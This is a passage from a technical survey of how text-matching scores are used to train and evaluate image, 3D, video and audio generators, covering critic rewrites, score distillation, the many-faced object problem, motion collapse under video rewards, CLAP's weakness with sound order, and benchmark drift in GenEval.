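| SD3.5-M, cold | 19.6 / 7.2% | 20.6 / 52.3% | 24.0 / 57.3% | 22.7 / 7.5% |
| SD3.5-M, vintage | 19.6 / 2.6% | 22.0 / 84.4% | 11.4 / 99.9% | 31.2 / 2.9% |
| FLUX.2-klein, sunset | 23.5 / 2.7% | 22.8 / 85.0% | 26.7 / 89.9% | 25.4 / 2.1% |
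| FLUX.2-klein, cold | 23.5 / 11.3% | 21.9 / 89.2% | 26.9 / 92.2% | 24.0 / 9.8% |
| FLUX.2-klein, vintage | 23.5 / 3.8% | 25.6 / 93.4% | 28.5 / 94.2% | 24.4 / 2.7% |

Soft-TIFA doesn't directly penalise an image for including a sunset that wasn't in the prompt. The cross-author pair has the highest score in four of the eight rows, although most of its pictures have the unwanted style. The style does sometimes lower the score. With the vintage critic, SD3.5-M began to draw distant meadows in which the requested objects shrank or vanished.

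These habits are much stronger than ordinary ones because the critic repeated the same style in every rewrite. Without the instruction, the effects were smaller and less regular. On SD3.5-M, training on the whole rewrite lowered the share of pictures with a plain background from 62% to 48%, while on Qwen-Image-2512 the share hardly changed. Hindsight Twins raised the share on SD3.5-M to 76%, and to 83% with longer training, although nobody had asked for plain backgrounds.

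### Gains on held-out prompts

The researchers also trained each generator on 400 GenEval 2 prompts with the default critic and tested it on the other 400. The table shows Soft-TIFA scores for the final weights. The "user's words" row uses v(c) − v(h), which contains no scenery from the critic.

| Training | Qwen-Image-2512 | SD3.5-M | FLUX.2-klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 19.6 | 23.5 |
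| Whole rewrite | 34.8 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Cross-author pair | 41.9 | 28.5 | 22.4 |
| Correction in the user's words | 42.0 | 24.7 | 5.4 |
| Hindsight Twins | 44.7 | 27.5 | 26.3 |

With weights averaged over recent training steps, Hindsight Twins scored 45.3, 30.7 and 25.4, gains of 11.4, 11.1 and 1.9 points. It clearly outperforms the cross-author pair on Qwen-Image-2512. On SD3.5-M, which one scores higher depends on whether the weights are averaged, and the difference is within the variation between training runs.

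On Qwen-Image-2512, the correction in the user's words produced most of the gain without a rewrite. The same correction failed badly on FLUX.2-klein, so the surrounding scene seems to make the correction more dependable across generators.

Improvement also depended on the kind of requirement. In a run on Qwen-Image-2512 that trained and tested on the same 800 prompts, accuracy on objects' attributes, such as colour, rose from 74.6% to 89.8%, and accuracy on counts rose from 66.7% to 74.6%. Accuracy on position barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.6%.

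All these results come from the method's developers, who used automated judges. The critic and the main judge are also both Qwen3-VL models. Scores from InternVL3.5 and GenEval's object detector improved for all three generators too, so errors shared by the critic and main judge are unlikely to explain all of the gains. But without human ratings, it is hard to know how much better the pictures look to people.

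### What the ablations show

The most direct test of the explanation is to put the rewrite term back into the target. With the sunset critic on SD3.5-M, giving the rewrite a quarter of the correction's weight raised the share of sunset pictures from 2.4% to 95.4% and lowered the score from 30.2 to 28.2. At equal weight, the score was 16.0, lower than the untrained generator's. With the default critic, the score fell only from 30.7 to 26.5.

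Copying the shared words' vectors also mattered. Without this step, the sunset critic reduced FLUX.2-klein's plain backgrounds from 62.3% to 14.9% but raised sunset pictures only from 2.0% to 4.7%. These figures come from one training run per version.

Asking the critic to write less was a poor substitute. The researchers adapted the rules of *UniEvo-VL*, which tell the critic not to add details beyond its diagnosis. On SD3.5-M, training on these shorter rewrites scored 20.1, and training with the sunset critic still produced sunsets in 75.5% of pictures. When the critic could add only words of emphasis, the score was 19.5, the same as without training. Shorter rewrites also lowered the score of Hindsight Twins, from 30.9 to 27.2 and then 24.8.

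Random mistakes by the critic did less harm than a consistent bias. When the researchers replaced half of the critiques with critiques of other pictures, Hindsight Twins' score fell from 30.9 to 28.4 and no new style appeared. Unrelated errors partly cancel because they push the generator in different directions, whereas a preference for sunsets always pushes it the same way.

### When the extra detail is the aim

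A whole rewrite can be a useful training target if developers want the detail it adds. In *PE-OPSD*, Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol expand short prompts to more than ten times their length without looking at any pictures. They then trained generators to reproduce the effect of the expanded prompts when given only the short ones. Z-Image-Turbo's GenEval score rose from 0.737 to 0.863 and its GenEval 2 score from 34.1 to 50.1. The untrained generator scored slightly lower with expanded prompts (0.850 and 47.9). People preferred the trained generator's pictures in 66% of comparisons for fidelity to the prompt and 58% for visual appeal.

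That is good evidence against a general claim that whole rewrites barely help. The cancellation argument implies little gain only if the rewrite leaves the generator about as likely to make the mistake, and these expanded prompts clearly made mistakes less likely. The training set was also far larger, with 20,000 prompts for GenEval 2 alone. On SD3.5-M, which both studies used, the gain was smaller, from 17.6 to 22.6. The human comparisons didn't measure variety.

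*Dreaming in Flow* (2026) uses criticism to train a model in both generating and understanding images. To improve later pictures, the model compares how the prompt, its own finished picture and a repair instruction would each steer the same noisy image, and learns from the differences. To improve its understanding, it writes a caption for the picture and tries to recreate the scene from that caption.

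Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, trained the image generator Z-Image-Turbo on prompts from an agent, a program that plans a picture, inspects the result and tries again. Attaching the agent raised the generator's average on four benchmarks from 60.5 to 81.8. Training raised the average without the agent to 65.1, a gain about a fifth as large.

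Wang and colleagues also gave the teacher the user's request together with an agent prompt written for a different task. GenEval and GenEval 2 scores then fell below those of the untrained generator, so the content of the matching prompt mattered on those benchmarks. But on WISE, which tests world knowledge, the mismatched prompts still produced 5.7 of the 7.1 points gained with matching ones, and on R2I-Bench, which tests reasoning, they produced 2.9 of 4.0. The gains on those two benchmarks probably came mostly from something the agent's prompts had in common, such as their style or level of detail, rather than from the solution to a particular request.

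## Text objectives for 3D, video and sound

An image scorer receives the whole picture, but it receives a 3D object one rendered view at a time and often receives a video as separate frames. A sound scorer usually receives the whole clip but compresses several seconds into one vector. So errors in how the views, frames or sounds fit together may not change the score.

### Dream Fields

Captioned 3D models are scarce, so Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, used CLIP to make objects without any 3D training data. Each object is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network with weights θ that takes a point in space and returns a density and a colour. To render a picture, the program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it:

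pixel colour = Σ wᵢ cᵢ, where wᵢ = αᵢ Π_{j<i} (1 − αⱼ)

Here cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th segment of the ray. A segment's colour contributes only if the segment contains material and nothing opaque is in front of it.

Each training step picks a random camera direction p, renders the picture I(θ, p) and changes θ to reduce

L_CLIP = −g(I(θ, p)) · h(y)

where g and h are CLIP's encoders, with vectors of length 1, and y is the prompt. On its own, this loss produced half-transparent floating fragments that satisfied CLIP but not people. Jain and colleagues therefore confined the object to a cube, rewarded transparency up to a target of 88%, and put random backgrounds behind the object.

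In a test of the results, several models tried to pick the right caption for each rendered object. The version of CLIP used in the optimisation was right for 93.5% of objects. A second version, trained on the same collection of pictures, was right for 59.8%, and a model trained on a different collection for 35.6%. On real photographs the three models were about equally accurate (79.1%, 77.1% and 75.2%). The second version of CLIP probably shares some of the first one's errors, which would make it a more lenient test than the third model.

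Colour can also hide a bad shape. A later team rebuilt Dream Fields with a better renderer, and the second version of CLIP matched 78.6% of the coloured renders to the right caption, slightly more than for real photographs. When the team removed the colour and left only the shaded surface, the figure fell to 1.3%, close to chance.

### Score distillation

That team was Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *DreamFusion*, who replaced CLIP with a text-to-image diffusion model called Imagen. The program renders a view x, mixes in random noise ε to get z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε, and has Imagen predict the noise from z_t and the prompt. It then updates the object with the gradient

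∇L = E_{t,ε} [ w(t) · ( ε̂(z_t; y, t) − ε ) · ∂x/∂θ ]

- **E** is the average over noise levels t and random draws of ε.
- **w(t)** sets how much each noise level counts.
- **ε̂ − ε** is the predicted noise minus the noise that the program actually added.
- **∂x/∂θ** describes how the rendered pixels change with the object's weights. It carries the correction for the pixels back through the renderer to the density and colour.

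The full derivative would also include a term for how the diffusion network's output changes with its input. Poole and colleagues left this term out because it takes a lot of computation and is unreliable at low noise, so the program never has to backpropagate through Imagen.

The difference between the two noises is easier to interpret as a difference between pictures. Imagen's prediction implies a clean picture x̂ = (z_t − σ_t ε̂)/α_t, and therefore

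ε̂ − ε = (α_t/σ_t)(x − x̂)

Each update moves the render x towards x̂, Imagen's estimate of the image without the noise. Poole and colleagues use the weighting w(t) = σ_t², so the difference between x and x̂ is multiplied by α_t σ_t. This factor is largest when the image and the noise have equal weight.

DreamFusion took 15,000 steps to make one object, or about an hour and a half on a machine with four chips. Some of the training renders had no colour, so a squirrel painted on a flat board would no longer satisfy the text objective. On colourless renders, a third version of CLIP matched 58.5% of DreamFusion's objects to the right caption, compared with 1.4% of objects from the rebuilt Dream Fields.

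### The many-faced object

Both methods optimise an average of separate terms, one for each camera direction:

L(θ) = E_p [ ℓ( render(θ, p), y ) ]

Suppose the prompt is "a dog", and a view scores 0.32 if it shows the face, 0.30 if it shows the side and 0.24 if it shows the back (invented figures). Over four directions, an ordinary dog averages 0.29, while a dog with a face on every side averages 0.32. The shared 3D shape doesn't prevent this, because a four-faced dog is a consistent 3D object. No term in the average compares two views, so the score doesn't penalize the total number of faces.

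Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the two-faced Roman god. *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation* (2026) identifies viewpoint bias in the diffusion model's training pictures as a key cause. If 90% of the pictures a model associates with "a dog" show a face, the log-odds of a face are ln 9, or about 2.2, whatever the camera direction.

Poole and colleagues therefore add "front view", "side view", "back view" or "overhead view" to the prompt, depending on the camera. If only 30% of the pictures for "a dog, back view" show a face, the log-odds of a face become −0.85, which favours the back of the head. This works only as far as the diffusion model follows the added words. Without those words, DreamFusion made a bulldog with several heads. That version, the simplest, had the highest CLIP score on unlit colour renders, so a developer going by that score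 would have chosen it.

Later remedies differ in whether they change the objective. *Stratified Multi-View Aggregation for Score Distillation* (2026) averages the gradient over several views at each step, without increasing the total number of diffusion-model runs. This makes the updates less noisy and may make a second face less likely to form early. But if the program computes each view's gradient separately, the expected gradient does not change, so the four-faced dog still satisfies the objective as well as it did before.

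Retraining the diffusion model to produce several views together changes the objective, because a second face can then make the set of views less probable. But retraining takes a lot of compute and requires multi-view data, which DreamFusion was designed to work without. An earlier version of the structural-energy method, *Structural Energy-Guided Sampling for View-Consistent Text-to-3D* (2025), avoids retraining. It generates 20 extra back views for each prompt and uses their structure to guide the denoising.

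### Strong colours and similar objects

DreamFusion's results are often oversaturated, too smooth and much alike. The strong colours probably come from guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the prediction with the prompt and the prediction without it:

x̂ = x̂_prompt + ω ( x̂_prompt − x̂_no prompt )

Poole and colleagues set ω to 100, far above the usual values for images, because lower values gave oversmoothed objects. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel's predicted brightness is 0.60 with the prompt and 0.59 without it. The guided prediction is then 1.60, which is above the maximum, so the update pushes the colour towards its limit.

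Low variety has a different cause. Poole and colleagues show that their gradient minimises a weighted KL divergence from the noisy renders to the diffusion model's distribution. The amount of noise around a single object's renders is fixed, so the divergence can fall only if the picture becomes more probable. Ordinary sampling returns common and rare kinds of dog in proportion to their probability, but this search moves towards a peak in probability wherever it starts. In practice, different random starts gave nearly the same object.

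*ProlificDreamer* (2023) introduced variational score distillation, which replaces the added noise ε with the prediction of a second network that keeps learning from the current renders. If several objects develop together, the second network learns which kinds of picture are already common among them, and the difference between the two networks' predictions makes the objects less alike. *Dive3D* (2025) instead replaces the KL divergence with another measure, score implicit matching.

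### Measuring 3D alignment

Researchers usually score a 3D object by scoring several views of it and averaging the results. Lin and colleagues did this with VQAScore, the probability that a model answers "yes" to one question about the whole prompt. They also collected over 1,000 human ratings of objects from six text-to-3D models. VQAScore ranked pairs of objects in the same order as people did in 68.6% of cases, compared with 66.3% for ImageReward and 61.0% for CLIPScore. Averaging over nine views worked nearly as well as averaging over 120.

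*Eval3D* (2025) has a vision-language model answer separate questions about each view, in the manner of TIFA and DSG. The four-faced dog passes this test because each view shows only one face, so the model answers "yes" every time to both "Is there a dog?" and "Does the dog have one face?" Detecting the extra faces requires a question about all the views at once. *Structural Energy-Guided Sampling* takes a similar approach with its Janus Problem Rate, for which it renders objects for 124 prompts from four directions each.

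Other evaluations score the match to the prompt separately from the quality of the shape. *DreamCS* (2025) asks people to rate a mesh for its match to the text, the plausibility of its geometry, and the fit between geometry and texture. A vision-language model rates the same three properties from renders that include maps of surface direction, which reveal flat surfaces that colour can hide. *Gen3DEval* (2025) trained a vision-language model for this kind of judgement and found that GPT-4o agreed with people significantly less than the trained model did. In *AssetGen* (2026), evaluators inspected 195 objects, including their wireframes, in an interactive viewer instead of rating fixed views. Those objects were generated from input pictures, so the study didn't test how well they matched a text.

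### Video: what separate frames leave out

The simplest video score averages an image score over T frames:

S = (1/T) Σ s(frame_t, prompt)

If a correct video for the prompt "a red cube slides into a blue sphere, and the sphere rolls away" is played backwards, the sphere rolls up to the cube and the cube backs off. S is identical because the frames are the same. Causation is even harder to capture. If the sphere starts to roll just before the cube arrives, nearly every frame looks like one from a correct video.

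This score doesn't reward motion either. The average can't exceed the score of the best frame, so a still video that repeats that frame always scores at least as high as the original. Developers often add a term for consistency between neighbouring frames to prevent flicker, but a still video also gets the best possible score on that term.

Agreement with human ratings can hide all this. Lin and colleagues averaged VQAScore over video frames, and the result matched people's ordering of videos in 66.5% of cases, compared with 59.9% for CLIPScore. Using four frames worked nearly as well as using 36, which suggests that the ratings depended mostly on what was in the video. Lin and colleagues say that their score doesn't evaluate motion.

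Scorers that take in a whole clip can do better, but they don't automatically use the order of its frames. *TPD* (2026) describes its whole-clip score as insensitive to order by construction, so it also scores the early and late parts separately. More encouragingly, *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) found that reordering the events in captions reduced their agreement with video vectors most for the video models that matched text best.

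Reversing the clips is a simple way to test whether a particular scorer responds to the order of events. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) used this test to measure how much of a video-search model's improvement from further training depended on order. If the gain is a + b on normal clips and a − b on reversed ones, the share that depends on order is b/(a + b). This share was 77% on one benchmark and 29% on another, so a higher score on a benchmark of time-sensitive search may come mostly from other improvements.

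### Motion collapse

In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of how video scores affect motion. They took videos that a model had edited according to an instruction and made three worse versions of each. One kept only every second frame and another only every fourth, repeating those frames to fill the gaps, while the third froze the first frame. People preferred the original to the mildest version 96% of the time, in a study that collected 500 votes from 25 people, including some on other kinds of comparison.

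The table shows average scores for 120 videos. The last column is the share of cases in which one of the three worse versions got the highest score. Random scores would give 75%, since three of the four candidates are worse versions.

| Score | Original | Every 2nd frame | Every 4th frame | Frozen | Worse version wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency between frames | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
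| VideoScore | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, match to text | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

VideoScore and VideoReward are reward models trained on human ratings of videos. Li and colleagues describe both as biased towards less motion, but their overall results are close to what random scores would give, so the amount of motion seems to have little effect on them. VideoReward's motion score does wrongly favour less motion, while its text score responds correctly, but neither effect is visible in the overall score.

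A composite score for instruction-following, preservation of the source and consistency between frames selected a worse version 97% of the time. Yet its rank correlation with human quality ratings of the unaltered edits was 0.55, among the highest in the study, so a developer who checked only that correlation would have considered it a good reward.

Li and colleagues then trained two video models on these rewards by following the gradient through the last denoising step. The table shows the change in the amount of motion.

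| Reward | UniVideo | CogVideoX-2b |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Optical flow | −35% | −88% |
| Li and colleagues' own | +1% | +9% |

Training UniVideo with the composite reward removed most of the motion, while CLIP's text-match score rose by 0.05. The same reward increased motion on CogVideoX-2b, which suggests that a reward's bias doesn't fully determine what training will do, though that test used only eight source videos. Best-of-n selection with the composite caused no noticeable loss of motion, presumably because the candidates were ordinary outputs and none was frozen.

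Their own reward also receives the differences between neighbouring frames, and its training examples include videos with suppressed motion and videos with random jitter. Without the jitter examples, the reward could hardly distinguish real motion from shaking (53% correct). The finished reward never picked a worse version in the first test. That test resembles its training, but the reward also picked the original in 91% to 100% of cases with three kinds of suppression that it hadn't been trained on.

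Loss of motion also occurs in text-to-video generation. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1, a small open model, on a fixed reward that scores the compressed video before decoding. After 1,000 steps, the reward had risen from 0.636 to 0.742, while the share of videos with substantial motion had fallen from 68% to 28%. The score for keeping the subject consistent rose from 96.4 to 97.6, as expected when less moves. The timing of the motion loss is less certain, because the paper gives the share of videos with substantial motion at step 500 as 54% in one table and 67% in another.

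Their remedy is to keep retraining the reward on the generator's latest videos and on both good and bad real ones. With retraining alone, motion rose to 90% and then fell to 19%. With further terms that tie the generator to real videos, motion was 87% at step 600, although image quality was still lower than before training (64.4 against 67.9).

Large video models have the same problem. According to the *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), training on a single score for frame quality made videos more static, and the developers added separate rewards for motion and for how well the video matched the text. They compute the motion reward on greyscale video so that colour can't influence it. In *Reward-Forcing* (2026), applying ImageReward to random frames instead of only the last one lowered the amount of motion by more than 10 percentage points.

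Training on a text score can also merge actions that should happen in sequence. *EasyTune* (2026), a paper on generating human movement, describes a prompt in which a person squats, then stands up and moves forward. After too much training, the output still includes every requested action, but the person moves forward while squatting.

### CLAP and the order of sounds

CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) is the audio counterpart of CLIP, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. CLAPScore is the cosine similarity between a sound clip's vector and a text's vector. *Human-CLAP* (2025) sets negative values to zero, as CLIPScore does.

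Early models of this type had nearly as much trouble with the order of sounds as CLIP has with left and right. *Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language* (2023) took 176 sentences about one sound happening before or after another, and swapped "before" and "after". The true sentence was closer to the recording only about half the time, no better than guessing. An optimiser using such a score for "a dog barks before a car horn sounds" could add a missing bark to the audio, but wouldn't move the bark before the horn.

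This failure, like CLIP's trouble with binding, is at least partly due to training. *T-CLAP* (2024) retrained CLAP with captions that put the same events in different orders. The retrained model helped AudioLDM, a text-to-audio generator, produce sounds in the requested order, according to automatic measures and listeners.

### Agreement with listeners

CLAP can agree very poorly with listeners on unusual material. In *Amuse* (2024), a study of a songwriting tool, listeners compared pairs of synthetic clips for how well they matched a set of keywords. They chose the clip with the higher CLAP score in 48.67% of cases, and the correlation was 0.05. CLAP's averages over many clips still ranked the three systems in the same order as the listeners did, but the differences were tiny (26.3%, 26.6% and 26.9%). Such a score might be good enough to compare systems and still be useless for choosing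 between two clips.

For everyday sounds, *RELATE* (2025) collected listeners' ratings of how well sounds matched texts and trained a model to predict those ratings. Its predictions were closer to the ratings than those of two common versions of CLAP, except for animal sounds and sounds from ambiguous sources. The advantage was largest for music.

Question-answering scores exist for sound too. *AQAScore* (2026) uses the probability that an audio-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the audio contains the sound events described by the text. *Resonate* (2026) trains a text-to-audio generator on that probability, rescaled so that "yes" and "no" sum to 1. Read literally, the question is only about presence, so "yes" would be correct for a clip with the right sounds in the wrong order. *Can Large Audio-Language Models Truly Hear?* (2024) tests order directly by asking whether a bark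 comes before a horn in each of two recordings with opposite orders, so a model that always answers "yes" gets one of them wrong.

### Ranking and training with CLAP

Tango 2, a 2024 text-to-audio model by Majumder and colleagues, learned from Audio-Alpaca, a fixed collection of preferred and rejected clips. In many of the rejected clips, a requested sound is missing or the sounds are in the wrong order. *TangoFlux* (2024) makes new pairs during training. The generator produces several clips for each prompt, CLAP ranks them, and the best and worst form a pair for the next round of preference training.

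In a single round of training, these pairs gave better results than Audio-Alpaca on all three automatic measures. One of them, CLAPScore, was also used to rank the pairs, but the other two compare the clips with real recordings and are more independent. *TangoFlux* also tried best-of-n with up to 15 clips. The chosen clips were closer to the reference recordings by one measure and about as close by the other, so this mild selection doesn't appear to have done harm.

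A better match to the text doesn't imply better sound. In *SCORE* (2025), selecting outputs by CLAP score raised that score by 10.8% but raised an automatic rating of production quality by only 1.4%. Selecting by production quality raised the CLAP score slightly and lowered AQAScore. *SCORE* calls this evidence of "verifier hacking", but CLAP wasn't used for that selection, so the result may just reflect a difference between CLAP and AQAScore. Selecting by CLAP and production quality together raised CLAP by 9.2% and production quality by 8.4%.

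The conflict can be sharper with reinforcement learning. *AV-GRPO* (2026) trains a generator of video with sound, and its audio part learned to sacrifice CLAP score for large gains in sound quality and synchronisation. To counter this, the developers count the other two rewards only when a group's average CLAP score is above a threshold. Below it, CLAP alone determines the advantages.

Music generators can improve considerably on both kinds of score. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026), several stages of training raised the CLAP score from 0.230 to 0.285 and a preference reward from −0.392 to 0.533. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first two stages, which trained the generator on scored and selected clips. The final stage, preference optimisation, changed either score by only 0.002, less than the difference between two runs with different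 random seeds.

### Shared and specific failures

In all three media, a text score can rise while a property it doesn't measure gets worse or barely improves. The property was shape in Dream Fields, motion in the video experiments and production quality in *SCORE*. All three media also have a version of the bag-of-words problem, in which the right parts are present but wrongly arranged.

The form of that problem depends on the medium. Extra faces are specific to 3D, because only 3D scorers receive views that never show the whole object. Loss of motion is specific to video, where a generator can easily raise its score by repeating a good frame. Wrong order affects both video and sound, but is harder to explain in sound because CLAP receives the entire clip, including the order of events. Loss of variety is well documented for 3D, and Su and colleagues found that generated videos became more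 alike, as measured by their reward model's own features. The evidence for sound is too limited to tell, though *TangoFlux* reports no loss of variety with mild selection.

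## Checking whether the output matches the intent

Some of the evidence for judging a trained generator has to exist before training begins. Suppose a developer is about to train a generator on prompts like the one about the red cube and the blue sphere. A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the requirements, including any that the prompt leaves out. Here they are a red cube, a blue sphere, the cube on the left, and a photograph instead of a drawing. The list exposes a scorer that ignores something the author wants, and it stops anyone from changing the standard later to suit the pictures.
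2. Hold out some prompts. They should include whole combinations that never occur in training, such as every prompt with a green cone. If only the training prompts improve, the generator has learned those prompts and not the general skill.
3. Choose a judge from a different model family than the scorer. This catches reward hacking, because a trick that works on one model is less likely to work on a model with different training. Two preference reward models are often too similar for this.
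4. Run the unoptimised generator on the same prompts with the same starting noise. The comparison reveals damage to things the generator used to do well.
5. Measure variety, and count features that nobody requested. This catches mode collapse and habits such as adding a sunset to every scene.
6. Have people rate a random sample without knowing which generator made which picture. This catches errors that all the automatic judges share.

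### Lists, baselines and variety

A language model can write the list of requirements, but someone should check it, because later checks that rely on the list will miss any requirement left off it. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that corrects pictures without training. A vision-language model turns the prompt into a fixed list of checkable requirements. Detectors and other tools compare each picture with the list, and the system edits or redraws the picture until it passes or the system reaches its limit of 32 attempts. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the lists, it found 781 of 800 complete for the template-built prompts of GenEval 2, but only 147 of 200 for DrawBench, whose prompts are more varied. The missing items mostly concerned pose, style, who does what, and overall composition.

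Labeling the held-out prompts by what they test also helps. In *WeGenBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) tagged prompts by hand for requirements such as negation, spatial relations and attribute binding, and sorted them into five levels of difficulty. About a fifth of their English prompts for general scenes test negation. Suppose training lowers the pass rate on that fifth by 20 points and raises it by 10 points on the rest. The average still rises by 4 points, so the drop would be visible only when the results are split by tag.

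A fair baseline gives the original generator the same help as the trained one. In Mun and colleagues' tests, a single picture from FLUX.2-klein scored 34.2 on GenEval 2, and the best of 32 pictures scored 41.6. A training method that reached 40 would beat the plain generator but not the generator with selection, although selection requires generating 32 pictures for each one kept.

Measuring variety takes several pictures per prompt. Twenty different starting noises give 190 pairs of pictures. The average distance between the pictures in each pair, measured using vectors from a network not used in training, can be compared with the original generator's average. Unrequested features need a separate count because a scorer may not penalise them. In the experiments with a critic that favoured sunsets, most pictures came to show a sunset while the prompt-matching score hardly changed. A vision-language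 model can count sunsets in pictures from both generators, but a person first has to look through a page of pictures and notice that there are too many sunsets.

### How GenEval checks a picture

GenEval has already appeared here both as a scorer and as a judge. It contains 553 prompts for six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and two objects with different colours. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, built it around Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object. For each object it finds, the detector returns a box, an outline and a confidence. A program then makes up to four checks:

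- **Presence.** Every object in the prompt needs a detection with a confidence above 0.3.
- **Count.** The number of detections must equal the number in the prompt. The threshold here is 0.9, because the detector tends to return surplus boxes with low confidence when a picture contains several objects of the same kind.
- **Colour.** The program crops the picture to the object's box and paints everything outside the outline grey. CLIP then chooses the best caption from a set such as "a photo of a red bench" and "a photo of a blue bench".
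- **Position.** The program compares the centres of the two boxes. One object counts as left of the other only if the horizontal distance exceeds a margin that grows with the size of the boxes.

A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. The final score is the average of the six tasks' pass rates. The colour check avoids CLIP's trouble with binding colours to objects, because CLIP receives only one object at a time.

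The checks are transparent, but small details can make them fail. If a picture shows three cups and the detector's confidences are 0.97, 0.94 and 0.88 (invented figures), the program counts two cups and rejects the picture because the third falls below its confidence threshold. Ghosh and colleagues found that objects with holes could cause errors in the colour check, that the detector could put overlapping objects of the same kind in a single box, and that it made mistakes on clip art.

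GenEval agreed well with people when it came out. On 1,200 images, a third of them real pictures from a search, it matched human judgement 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all the raters agreed, it matched them 91% of the time. Overall it was only slightly ahead of CLIPScore, which reached 80% with a threshold tuned separately for each task, but on counting it led by 22 percentage points.

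### Benchmark drift

A fixed judge can become less accurate as the pictures it judges change. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. Before building GenEval 2, they tested the original GenEval on eight generators released over about three years. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the majority decided. The table compares the percentage of pictures people judged correct with the percentage GenEval accepted. The differences can be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

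| Generator | People | GenEval | People minus GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 |
| SD-XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 |

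The error affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. People rank Gemini 2.5 Flash Image first, but it ranks third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. Papers on new methods often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, much less than the judge's error on recent generators.

The net differences understate how often GenEval was wrong, because wrongly rejected images lower the score, wrongly accepted ones raise it, and the two can cancel. In the original study, GenEval and people disagreed on 17% of the images, yet the net error for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which supplied a third of them, is only about 2 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, wrong rejections must exceed wrong acceptances by almost 18 points. Part of the drift is probably because the errors used to cancel and now nearly all lower the score.

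Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to the detector's training. Dining tables in COCO usually have chairs or people around them and are usually photographed from above. In their example, the detector found a table in a picture from Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in one from Bagel. When the prompts were rewritten to be longer, people judged at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the four newest generators to be correct, and 96.7% of Gemini's, which leaves the benchmark almost no room to measure further improvement.

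This matters for training as well as testing. Reinforcement learning on GenEval's detector raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score to 95%, but the highest GenEval score in the human study was only 87.2%, even with rewritten prompts. Some of the trained generator's advantage may come from drawing objects in the way the detector recognises best. That would be fairly harmless reward hacking, since the objects are still there, but it isn't what the user asked for.

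Judges that answer questions can drift too. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore on three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version distinguished correct from incorrect pictures well for generators older than itself, but less well the newer the generator was. Soft-TIFA, which checks each requirement with a separate question, declined less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that simple questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar pictures, but warn that Soft-TIFA could drift over a longer period.

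### GenEval 2 and partial credit

GenEval 2 makes the prompts harder by adding requirements. Each of its 800 prompts has between 3 and 10 requirements, with 100 prompts for each number. Half of the 40 kinds of object are not in COCO, and the prompts also include materials, verbs and numbers up to seven. A typical long prompt is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

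In the human study, raters used a checklist to mark which requirements each picture met. One person rated each picture, because three raters had agreed unanimously 91% of the time in a pilot with 200 examples. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts had the highest share of pictures that met every requirement, at 35.8%, although its pictures met 85.3% of the individual requirements.

Those two figures are close to what independent errors would produce. If a picture meets each requirement with probability 0.853, it meets all of k requirements with probability 0.853ᵏ, which averages 38% for k from 3 to 10. Errors on single requirements, which were most frequent for counting, spatial relations and verbs, therefore explain most of the low result for complete prompts. That result isn't evidence that long prompts pose a special difficulty.

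Soft-TIFA's geometric mean scores generators higher on complete prompts than people do. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image gets 44.6 from Soft-TIFA and 31.0 from people, and Qwen-Image gets 33.8 and 26.8. One reason is that a geometric mean still gives a failed picture partial credit, while a person marking complete prompts gives it none. Published Soft-TIFA scores are thus useful for comparing generators but shouldn't be read as the share of correct pictures. For single requirements, Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean was within 2 points of the human result for each of the four newest generators.

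### The EPIC audit

Mun and colleagues also ran EPIC on the original GenEval, where it scored 90.0. They then gave the 227 pictures that GenEval had rejected to GPT-5.5, which judged that 190 of them (84%) met the requirements. It accepted all 19 pictures from tasks that only require objects to be present, 32 of 36 from position tasks, 35 of 41 from counting tasks, 29 of 41 from tasks with a single colour and 75 of 90 from tasks with two objects of different colours.

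If all 190 were correct, and GenEval had not wrongly accepted any pictures, EPIC's score would be about 98.4. The 8-point gap is close to the gap people found for Bagel and smaller than the one they found for Gemini, so the audit fits the evidence for drift.

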